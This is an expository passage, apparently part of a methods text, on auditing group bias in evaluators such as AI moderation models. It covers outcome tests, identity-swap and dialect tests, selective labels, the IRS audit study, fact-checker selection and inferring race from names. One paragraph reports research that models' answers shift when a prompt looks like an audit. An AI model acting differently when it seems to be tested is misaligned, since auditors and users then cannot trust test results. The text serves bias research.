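*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapted the robust outcome test to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair then decides whether to accept it. Acceptance is a benefit, so a group held to a higher bar should have fewer papers accepted, but those papers should be better. ICLR also publishes rejected submissions, so the team could check whether one group's rejected papers later did better than the other's.

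The team studied 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 points in the other. Gaps this large were common when the team randomly shuffled which papers had such an author, so chance could explain them. But the gap in the 2026 submissions was 2.8 points, and shuffling rarely produced one that large.

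If area chairs had set a higher bar for these papers, the accepted ones should have done better later. The team measured citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work, and where rejected papers eventually appeared. Its 27 tests also compared authors by country and gender. No group with a lower acceptance rate had reliably better outcomes. Accepted papers without a top-25 author received fewer citations than others with the same scores.

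One comparison shows why it helps to require both signs of bias. Area chairs accepted papers from outside Western, rich and democratic countries slightly more often than other papers with the same scores. But among accepted papers with the same scores, those from outside these countries received more citations, which would suggest a higher bar for them if the outcome test were used alone.

The null result does not show that the decisions were fair. The team adjusted for reviewer scores and used indirect measures of quality, so Gaebler and Goel's guarantee does not strictly apply. ICLR also hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers publicly before the decision. The institutional gap was 3.4 points for papers with such a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may have treated a prestigious institution as evidence of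 quality, though they could not show that any did.

### When group identity is accurate evidence

If area chairs did use prestige in this way, and prestige predicted quality accurately, no outcome test would reveal it. This is the statistical discrimination described earlier, in which an evaluator with a 50% threshold flagged an ambiguous post from B (60% likely to be a violation) but not the same post from A (40%). Posts right at the threshold break the rule half the time in both groups, so a marginal outcome test finds no difference. Hull therefore describes such tests as detecting departures from accurate statistical discrimination.

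Even an evaluator that ignores identity can fail the test. Suppose it flags this kind of ambiguous post regardless of who wrote it, and these are its least certain flags. They will be correct 40% of the time for A and 60% for B, so it looks as if the evaluator has a lower threshold for A. A test that changed only the author's apparent group would reverse both results, showing bias in the evaluator that uses identity but not in the one that ignores it.

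Careless decisions can also pass the outcome test. Hull describes research by Feigenberg and Miller on traffic stops in Texas, where troopers searched minority drivers at a higher rate but seemed to choose drivers nearly at random within each group. Marginal searches were about equally successful across groups. Similarly, if 10% of posts in each group break the rule and an evaluator randomly flags 10% of A's posts and 20% of B's, its precision will be 10% for both. The evaluator passes the test, although it wrongly flags twice the share of B's permitted posts.

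The discrimination that outcome tests miss can matter in practice. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City to discrimination, including both racial bias and statistical discrimination. It compares how defendants with the same potential for misconduct were treated. The nearest equivalent in moderation is comparing error rates, which requires labels for unflagged posts too.

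### Appeals and human review as outcomes

In moderation, an outcome test needs someone to judge whether each flagged post broke a rule. User appeals already give platforms one source of these judgments. Gaebler and Goel describe a precedent from the courts, in which Alesina and La Ferrara tested for racial bias in death sentences by looking at how often the sentences were overturned.

Appeal results can mislead if some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose that in scenario 2, 40% of A's wrongly flagged users appeal, compared with 10% of B's, and all of these appeals succeed. The platform will reverse 180 of A's 1,350 flags (13%) and 130 of B's 2,200 (6%). B's flags will look more reliable than A's, even though a much larger share of them are wrong.

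Dividing by the number of appeals does not solve this. If 5% of rightly flagged users in each group also appeal and lose, the success rate will be 80% for A and 74% for B, and both figures will mostly reflect who chose to appeal.

Reviewing a random sample of flagged posts removes this problem, but reviewers who know the model's verdict may defer to it. If they uphold half of the wrong flags in scenario 2, measured precision will be 83% for A and 70% for B, and the gap will shrink from 26 points to 13. To prevent this, the auditor can mix in unflagged posts and hide the verdicts. Hiding the verdicts does not help if reviewers share the model's bias, as in the earlier example where biased labels raised B's apparent precision to 86%.

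The decision or the group's status may affect later events, even though these can seem more objective than reviewers. In the ICLR study, prestigious authors may attract more citations for work of the same quality, which could hide a higher standard for everyone else. Authors also revise rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, although adjusting for the extent of revision hardly changed the results. The team could not trace about 30% of the rejected papers, and under extreme assumptions about those papers' citations, the difference between the groups could go in either direction.

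A platform that judged its flags by whether users broke the rules again would have a similar problem. If it watched B's flagged accounts more closely than A's, it would find more new violations among them, and its original flags on B would look more justified.

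## Changing the group and keeping the content

An *identity-swap test* can detect an evaluator that uses group identity as accurate evidence, which outcome tests cannot do. The auditor shows the evaluator the same post twice, attributed once to group A and once to group B. Either both versions break the rule or neither does, so the base rate is the same in both conditions, and any difference in flag rates must come from the evaluator. The auditor doesn't need reference labels or a list of features to adjust for.

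Social scientists have run such tests on people for at least fifty years. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous study in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so these studies compare averages. An AI model can judge each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other, so the auditor sees both verdicts on every item.

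### The paired comparison

If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the test estimates:

identity effect = average of (verdict on a post shown as B's − verdict on the same post shown as A's)

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 posts and gets these results:

| | Flagged when shown as B's | Passed when shown as B's |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged when shown as A's | 120 | 20 |
| Passed when shown as A's | 50 | 810 |

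The evaluator flags 17% of the posts when they appear to come from B and 14% when they appear to come from A, so the identity effect is 3 points. The 930 posts with the same verdict in both versions cancel out, and the margin of error depends almost entirely on the 70 that flipped. With f₁ flips against B, f₂ flips against A and n posts, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[f₁ + f₂ − (f₁ − f₂)² / n] / n

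The margin of error here is 1.6 points. If the auditor had instead shown 1,000 posts as A's and a different 1,000 as B's, the margin would have been 3.2 points, too wide to rule out an effect of zero. McNemar's test, a common significance test for paired data, checks whether flips go one way more often than the other. If identity had no effect, they would go each way equally often, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

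The average effect is 3 points, but 7% of the verdicts changed. Some of those changes may be noise, because many models give different verdicts when they read identical text twice. The auditor can measure this noise by running some unchanged posts twice. If 2% of those verdicts flip, noise would explain about 20 of the 70 flips. This check matters most when equal numbers of verdicts flip in each direction. With 35 each way, the average effect would be zero even if the apparent author had changed many individual verdicts.

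The test also doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. If the 50 posts that the evaluator flagged only when they were attributed to B are violations, the evaluator is too lenient toward A rather than too harsh on B. Labeling the 70 posts whose verdicts flipped would show which verdicts were wrong.

### Names and identity terms

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and titles to cover four races and two genders. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less.

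The raw scores were less consistent. On the original applications, GPT-3.5 gave a score of at least 4 to white applicants more often than to Black or Hispanic applicants, though this estimate was imprecise. With qualifications held fixed, it slightly favored the minority applicants. Gaebler and colleagues later suggested that such preferences come from companies' efforts to correct bias after a model's initial training.

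Research on hate speech more often changes the group a post mentions. Hartmann and colleagues included such swaps in their audit of moderation services because differences in error rates between groups can reflect the mix of posts in a benchmark. Wang and Song used 325 hateful and 96 acceptable sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. Changing the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentences for the model Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

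Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups. Wang and Song tried to fix this by adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap fell to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

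### Changing the stated source

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral how far they agreed with 4,800 AI-written statements on 24 topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, such as no source, "a person", "a person from China" or a named AI model, giving 192,000 ratings in total.

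All four models gave lower agreement scores to statements attributed to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average drop, 6.2 points on a 100-point scale. Its drop on international relations was 24.4 points. It scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle. On the war in Gaza, attributing statements to a person from China raised agreement slightly, by 1.2 points.

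The effect of a source can therefore depend on what the text argues. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered experiment that tested this by pairing the same sources with opposing arguments. It collected 2,976 ratings of six texts from six AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings to two arguments about AI policy:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group | Attributed to College Republicans |
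|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A fixed preference for one source would have produced the same gap in both rows. An auditor who averaged the rows would report that the model favors College Republicans by 0.13, which describes neither argument well. The size of the effect also varied by system, and it was small for GPT-4o on every pair tested.

It is unclear whether source labels influence models more than they influence people. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that LLMs read Austrian political statements as more positive with a left-wing party's name attached and more negative with a right-wing party's. The names of the two center parties also affected the LLMs, whereas an earlier experiment found that human coders were affected only by the names of parties at the extremes. But in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which asked people and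 models to spot logical fallacies, source labels influenced people more than models.

### Translating between dialects

Sociolinguists have long used the *matched guise* method, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two languages or dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted it for language models, using texts in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. The standard English texts were translations of the AAE texts in one version of the test, while the two sets differed in meaning in the other.

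*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* applied the matched version to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found the 9-point toxicity gap mentioned earlier. The models also judged writers worth hiring 30.5 points less often when they introduced themselves in AAE. When first names signaled race instead, all 19 models favored Black-sounding names, by an average of 3.1 points. An audit that tested only names would have missed the much larger penalty for dialect.

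The dialect results come from 144,402 responses but only 35 pairs of texts (15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages). Repeating the same texts makes the estimates for those texts precise but doesn't show how well the results generalize to others. The study created its AAE versions by adding grammatical features to standard English, so they may not resemble what people really write.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead began with real tweets in AAE and had an AI model translate them into standard English. Three native AAE speakers checked the translations. All six models tested favored the standard English versions. This approach keeps the AAE natural, but the checkers can miss small changes in meaning.

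In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signaling a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favored. The result of an audit that used a single cue would have differed from the majority result across cues 32.4% of the time.

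A cue that signals a person's group also changes other parts of the input. Dialect alters grammar and reading level, for example, and earlier conversations add length and new subjects. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

### Removing identity cues

*Blinding* removes the cues instead of swapping them. An auditor can compare verdicts on original and blinded posts, and a platform can use blinding as a remedy. But blinding often leaves proxies for group identity. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real applications, the gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

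Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested such proxies. From 100 neutral résumés without names, they created 4,000 variants that used languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to suggest one of four ethnicities in Singapore and one of two genders. These clues were enough to affect the models' hiring decisions. Deleting the languages section as well may not be enough, since *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that LLMs infer applicants' backgrounds from context.

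A gap that remains after blinding is hard to interpret. If the extra false flags in scenario 2 came from B's names, hiding the names would lower B's flag rate from 22% to 13.5%. If they came from B's dialect, the rate would stay at 22%, as it would in scenario 1, where the groups do behave differently.

### How a swap can mislead

Swapping the group may change the correct verdict. "Our party voted for the 2010 health care law" is true when a Democratic member of Congress says it and false when a Republican does, so a good fact-checker should treat the two versions differently. Reclaimed slurs raise the same problem, so Wang and Song left 81 sets of test sentences about them out of the comparison.

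Whether a judgment is wrong also depends on the rule the evaluator received. Hy4's extra misses for immigrants were errors according to the benchmark's labels, but the added definition had arguably made those sentences permissible. An auditor can check for such cases by having people label both versions of each sentence under that rule.

Sometimes the source is legitimate evidence. Loi argues that when nobody can verify a claim directly, it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax is a different kind of evidence from the same argument made by an environmental group. But an evaluator should keep this reason to trust the testimony separate from the quality of the reasoning. The source is even less relevant under a moderation rule that covers only the text.

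Edited posts can look unnatural, for instance when a post full of one group's local references appears under a name typical of the other group. The evaluator may then react to the mismatch rather than to the group.

A model may also respond differently because the prompt looks like a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' political answers shifted with the apparent identity of the person asking. A similar effect could explain why models favor minority names in hiring, since swapping names on résumés is a well-known test. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* suggests instead that developers have corrected the bias auditors can most easily see. Either way, good results on a familiar test are weak evidence of how a model would do on less familiar ones.

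The format of a question can make a model look biased when it isn't. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* found that forcing a model to choose between two résumés produced a ratio of 0.39 between groups' selection rates. The ratio came from the answer format and the order of the résumés rather than from group bias. An auditor can guard against this by reversing the order and allowing ties, or by having the model judge each item separately.

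### How much of the gap a swap explains

A positive result shows that a particular cue changed this evaluator's verdicts on these posts. If the correct verdict does not depend on who wrote the post, that change is evaluator bias. A null result is weaker evidence, because even if the estimated effect were zero, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, identity could still explain about a fifth of the 8.5-point gap between A and B. A null result also would not rule out effects from other cues, such as dialect.

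Even a large effect does not show how much of the observed gap comes from identity. For that, the auditor needs random samples of both groups' real posts, with the platform's own model, instructions and identity cues. The flag rates on posts shown under their true group are already known. The auditor then runs each group's posts under the other group's identity. Suppose the results in scenario 2 are:

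| | Shown as A's | Shown as B's |
|---|---|---|
| A's posts | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| B's posts | 15% | 22% |

If every post appeared to come from A, the gap would be 1.5 points, so the cue accounts for 7 of the 8.5 points. If every post appeared to come from B, the gap would be 5.5 points, and the cue would account for only 3. The auditor should report both figures. They differ because the cue affects B's posts more than A's, possibly because more of B's posts are ambiguous.

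The part of the gap that the cue does not explain may also come from errors rather than a real difference in behavior. In scenario 2, the base rates are equal, so the remaining 1.5 or 5.5 points must come from errors too, such as misreading B's dialect.

### Can group membership change on its own?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. In their view, race consists partly of the social meaning of names, schools, neighborhoods and other facts about a person. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the objection with a man named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If we imagine him as white but keep his name and education, their social meaning changes, and if we change them too, we have changed more than his race. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that this problem undermines the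 usual definition of discrimination as the causal effect of race.

One reply is that the test only has to change what the evaluator sees. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets experiments with random names as changing the perception of race rather than race itself. This interpretation supports the finding that a name changed a verdict, but it can miss harms that do not depend on perceived race. In experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo2-7B never identified users of African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's.

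Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. On this view, changing someone's race always means changing some of those features, just as turning a red object blue always means changing its shade. Researchers have to state which features they count as part of race, and others can challenge that choice.

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that measuring a causal effect does not require holding everything else equal. A researcher could compare how a prosecutor treats a Black and a white suspect arrested in the same neighborhood, or let the neighborhood vary as it typically does between the groups. Both comparisons measure causal effects, but different ones. When Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on political candidates, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits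 were held equal, but preferred the Hispanic candidate when those traits varied with ethnicity.

Swapping only the name and swapping the dialect are both legitimate tests in a moderation audit. An auditor can also vary names, dialect and topics together to see how the evaluator treats posts typical of each group. But whether the post breaks the rule has to stay fixed, or the comparison will again mix evaluator bias with real differences in behavior.

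## How items are selected and groups are inferred

An evaluator that passes every identity-swap test can still flag one group more often because of how posts are selected for review. Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts, 10% of each group's posts should be flagged, and the evaluator never makes a mistake. If the platform sends it a random 20% of A's posts and 40% of B's, it will flag about 200 posts from A and 400 from B.

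Records of what the evaluator reviewed would resolve this case, because they would show that it flagged 10% of the reviewed posts in each group. But platforms often choose posts for review because users reported them or a cheaper model marked them as suspicious. Suppose this targeting works better for A, so that 600 of A's 2,000 reviewed posts break the rule, compared with 800 of B's 4,000. If the evaluator flags exactly those posts, B has more flags, but A has a higher flag rate among reviewed posts (30% against 20%). Each group still has 1,000 violations in total, so both comparisons are misleading.

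### Selective labels

Selection also limits what an auditor can learn about errors. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe *selective labels*, a problem that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. For example, a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the problem in policing, medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation.

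If reviewers check only flagged posts, the auditor learns the evaluator's precision but not its sensitivity. In scenario 1, they would find that 900 of A's 1,350 flagged posts break the rule. Anywhere from none to all of the other 8,650 posts could also break it, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%, and the false positive rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that such data do not determine differences in error rates without further assumptions.

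In scenario 3, checking only flagged posts would reveal almost nothing wrong, because precision is similar for both groups and all the violations the evaluator missed are among the unflagged posts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes checking only flagged records as common practice, but it audits unflagged ones too.

Sampling posts from the public site creates the opposite problem. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) notes that researchers usually sample content after moderation, because that is what is available to them, so they miss whatever the platform has removed. If the platform in scenario 3 removed every flagged post, violations would make up 1.2% of A's remaining posts and 12.1% of B's. B would seem to break the rule ten times as often as A, when the true ratio is two to one.

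### Random audits, known probabilities and bounds

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged posts. If 500 are checked from each group in scenario 3, there should be about 6 violations in A's sample and 61 in B's. When misses are rarer, the sample has to be larger. In one test in *Who Is the Regression About?*, a pilot audit of 400 records found only four misses, too few to show whether further checks should focus on flagged or unflagged records. A pilot of 1,500 records was large enough.

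An auditor can give posts different chances of selection, as long as each chance is known and none is zero. Pinterest's daily sample works this way. Suppose an auditor checks half of A's 1,000 riskiest posts and 5% of the other 9,000, and finds 400 violations in the first set and 10 in the second. Each violation in the first set stands for 2 and each in the second for 20, so the 950 labeled posts give an estimate of 800 + 200 = 1,000 violations.

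Repairing a selective sample afterwards is harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that standard corrections for selection often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For instance, if nobody checked a certain kind of post, there are no labels to reweight. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a model to predict the missing labels. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely unchecked posts resemble checked ones with the same features.

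An auditor who cannot check unflagged posts can report a range. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose bounding the quality of moderation from records that platforms already hold. A range of 9% to 100% is too wide to be useful, but outside knowledge can narrow it. If at most 2% of A's unflagged posts break the rule, the evaluator's sensitivity for A is at least 84%. The limit has to hold for each group separately. Applying A's limit to B in scenario 3 would give a sensitivity of at least 85%, when the true figure is 47.5%.

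### Race and tax audits in the United States

Random checks helped researchers explain a large racial gap in American tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated taxpayers' race from names and addresses on about 148 million returns for 2014, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

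Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and is larger for those with children. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. Software selected most of these returns for audit without using race, so the gap is unlikely to come from treating identical returns differently.

Black claimants might have underreported their taxes more. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because they reveal the correct tax only for the returns that the IRS chose to examine. However, the IRS also examines a random sample of returns almost line by line each year. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and combined them with the ordinary ones:

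audit rate at a given level of underreporting = overall audit rate × share of audited returns at that level / share of all returns at that level

They applied this formula to each racial group, using the random audits to estimate the last term. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group's returns. If 20% of those audited returns underreport by a certain amount, but 10% of all the group's returns do, then the IRS audits 6% of the group's returns that underreport by that amount.

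Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but at every level of underreporting, their estimated audit rate was higher than that of other claimants. The people who underreported the very largest amounts were also disproportionately non-Black. The real difference in total underreporting between the groups did not explain the gap in audits.

The team then simulated other ways of choosing the same share of claimants (1.45%). "Perfect knowledge" in the table means ranking returns by what the random audits found, which the IRS could not know in advance.

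| How the IRS selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits in 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS is trying to detect. Its main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Large overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The random audits found such errors on 27 to 31% of Black claimants' returns and 15 to 16% of others'. One likely reason is that Black Americans marry at lower rates, and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support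 the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax usually came from unreported business income, and the taxpayers who owed them were disproportionately non-Black.

As with the ban on slurs, a group's base rate depends on what the rule counts. Here, what the rule counts also affects the cost of audits. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that if the IRS targeted total underreporting and kept the number of EITC audits the same, those audits would cost nearly ten times as much, although the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost.

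The focus on credits explains only part of the gap. Perfect detection of overclaims would produce a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 2 points by the same measure. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the excess. For example, birth records lacked the father's identity for 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is eligible. The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee, 2024) also cites missing data on parents as a contributor and reports significant progress in filling in that data.

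An outcome test based on ordinary audits could be misleading here. When a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, and that people who don't respond may still be eligible. Counting every audit that led to a correction as a violation would therefore misclassify some eligible people.

The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity. It reduced mail audits of refundable credits in fiscal year 2024 and changed how it selects EITC cases, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2025). The inspector general's summary, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, adds that the IRS was testing two new selection models but did not yet have results.

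### Which politicians fact-checkers examine

Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and critics accuse them of concentrating on Republicans. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted how often PolitiFact, the largest American fact-checking organization, checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. The count included members PolitiFact never checked, because leaving them out would have been another case of selection.

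Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats (interval −0.09 to 0.16), after adjustment for prominence, social media activity and the quality of what members shared. Party leaders received about two more a year than other members. Most members received no checks, and 20% of members received 90% of the checks.

The average member received only 0.38 checks a year, so in relative terms the interval runs from about 25% fewer checks of Republicans to about 40% more. The results are evidence against a large partisan imbalance but do not rule out a moderate one. They cover only the number of checks by one organization, not whether its ratings were fair.

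Even if fact-checkers examined both parties equally often, the share of each party's checked claims that proved false would not be its base rate. They might pick the most doubtful claims from one party and more ordinary ones from the other. Greene and colleagues propose adding checks of a random sample of members, stratified by state and seniority. This would make the set of politicians more representative, but fact-checkers would also need a consistent way to choose among each member's claims.

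The kind of claim also affects whether it gets checked. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined rumors about the 2022 American midterm elections and found that fact-checkers had covered only 47% of them. They checked every rumor about improbable results but relatively few about voter suppression, perhaps because first-person accounts are harder to disprove. Right-leaning rumors seemed to get more checks, but according to the study, raw comparisons probably overstate the partisan difference because the two sides spread different kinds of rumors. When users choose the posts, as with requests to Grok, the sample reflects their interests instead.

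### What happens when the group is a guess

Many audits also have to guess who belongs to each group, using names, addresses, dialect or the accounts that people follow. Suppose the evaluator flags 13.5% of A's posts and 22% of B's, and the auditor's classifier puts a random 20% of each group's posts in the wrong group. If the groups are the same size, the posts labeled A will have a flag rate of 0.8 × 13.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 15.2%, and those labeled B one of 20.3%. The gap shrinks from 8.5 points to 5.1. In general, when the errors are random:

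measured gap = true gap × (share of posts labeled B that are B's − share of posts labeled A that are B's)

The loss is greater when one group is small. If B wrote only 10% of the posts, the same classifier would mislabel so many of A's posts that only 31% of the posts labeled B would be B's, and the measured gap would fall to 2.4 points.

Errors related to the outcome can distort the gap in either direction. Suppose the classifier recognizes all of A's posts but mistakes 2,000 of B's 10,000 posts for A's. The evaluator still flags 2,200 of B's posts in total, and only the share of flags among the mislabeled posts varies:

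| Flag rate among B's mislabeled posts | Posts labeled A | Posts labeled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.9% | 25.0% | 12.1 points |
| 22%, the same as B's other posts | 14.9% | 22.0% | 7.1 points |
| 40% | 17.9% | 17.5% | −0.4 points |

The first row could describe an audit that infers the group from dialect. If the evaluator also reacts to dialect, it will be most likely to flag the posts that the classifier recognizes as B's, and the audit will exaggerate the gap. In the third row, a real gap of 8.5 points disappears.

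### How the tax study bounded the gap

Elzayn and colleagues used first name, surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, rather than assigning each one to a race, and then calculated the gap in two ways. In a simpler example of this approach, an auditor knows only which of two equally large forums each post came from. Members of group B wrote 20% of the posts in the first forum and 80% in the second. The evaluator flagged 15.2% of all posts in the first forum and 20.3% in the second.

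The first method assigns 80% of each post in the second forum to B and 20% to A, and does the reverse in the first forum. This gives flag rates of 16.2% for A and 19.3% for B, a gap of 3.1 points. The second method fits a straight line to the flag rate against B's share of members. The flag rate rises by 5.1 points as B's share rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 8.5 points between a forum with no B members and one with only B members.

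Either answer could be correct. If the evaluator flags A's and B's posts equally often within each forum, the true gap is 3.1 points. If the flag rate depends only on the author's group and not on the forum, it is 8.5 points. If being in group B and posting in the second forum each raise the flag rate, the truth lies somewhere in between. The general formulas are:

weighted estimate = true gap − (average covariance of flag and group, at equal probability) / variance of group

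straight-line estimate = true gap + (average covariance of flag and probability, within each group) / variance of probability

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances have the same sign. In the tax study, both are positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, within each race, it audits people more often when that probability is higher. The weighted estimate of the gap was 0.81 percentage points (1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others), and the straight-line estimate was 1.34 points (1.71% and 0.36%). These rates give the ratios of 2.9 and 4.7.

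To test the conditions, the team matched tax returns to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held overall and among EITC claimants. When the team reweighted this sample to resemble the country, the gaps based on self-reported race fell inside the national ranges:

| Taxpayers | National range | Gap using self-reported race, reweighted sample |
|---|---|---|
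| All | 0.81 to 1.34 points | 1.28 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.95 to 2.89 points | 2.39 points |
| Others | 0.10 to 0.18 points | 0.27 points |

For people who did not claim the EITC, the data did not confirm the second condition, and the gap was larger than the supposed upper bound. The method also needs well-calibrated probabilities. Without the two conditions, bounds from an earlier method could not show which group the IRS audited more.

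### Language models that classify names

LLMs can now guess race from names more accurately than some older tools. Dasanaike (2026) found in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* that Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of a racially balanced sample of Florida voters. The standard method, which combines census data on surnames and places, reached 78.0% even with first and middle names added.

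Better group labels do not guarantee a better estimate of a gap. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested ten tools, including three LLMs, on names and compared the ones that infer race using about 20,000 North Carolina voters. In this sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Treating each tool's best guess as the person's race understated the gap for every tool, by 36% to 65%.

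Claude Haiku 4.5 classified only half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those. An older tool, pyethnicity, was right 94.1% of the time when limited to the half it was most confident about. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6 years. About 4.4 of those 6 years came from selection by Haiku itself, which often returned "Unknown" for older Black voters and so left them out of the comparison.

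Filling in Haiku's missing answers with pyethnicity's guesses nearly removed the error in the age gap, but the combined labels still understated the gap in party registration by 26 points. With standard census-based probabilities, a method called BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true registration gap. It uses probabilities instead of single guesses, and estimates race and the outcome together, so a person's party registration also helps to predict their race.

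BIRDiE is less reliable when the outcome depends on where people live. Dasanaike found that it overestimated racial gaps in voter turnout and neighborhood income, and that LLM labels came closest to the true gaps. The standard method mistakes Black voters for white ones more often in richer neighborhoods, and LLMs nearly halved this tendency in three states. But intervals built from a classifier trained on LLM labels contained the true value for only 5 of 12 gaps in turnout and income, and for none of 6 gaps in party registration.

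LLMs can also supply the name data that the standard method lacks in many countries. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) combines LLM-generated lists of names typical of each group with data on where the groups live. On American voter files, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, this method gave well-calibrated probabilities of group membership and estimated disparities about as precisely as existing methods.

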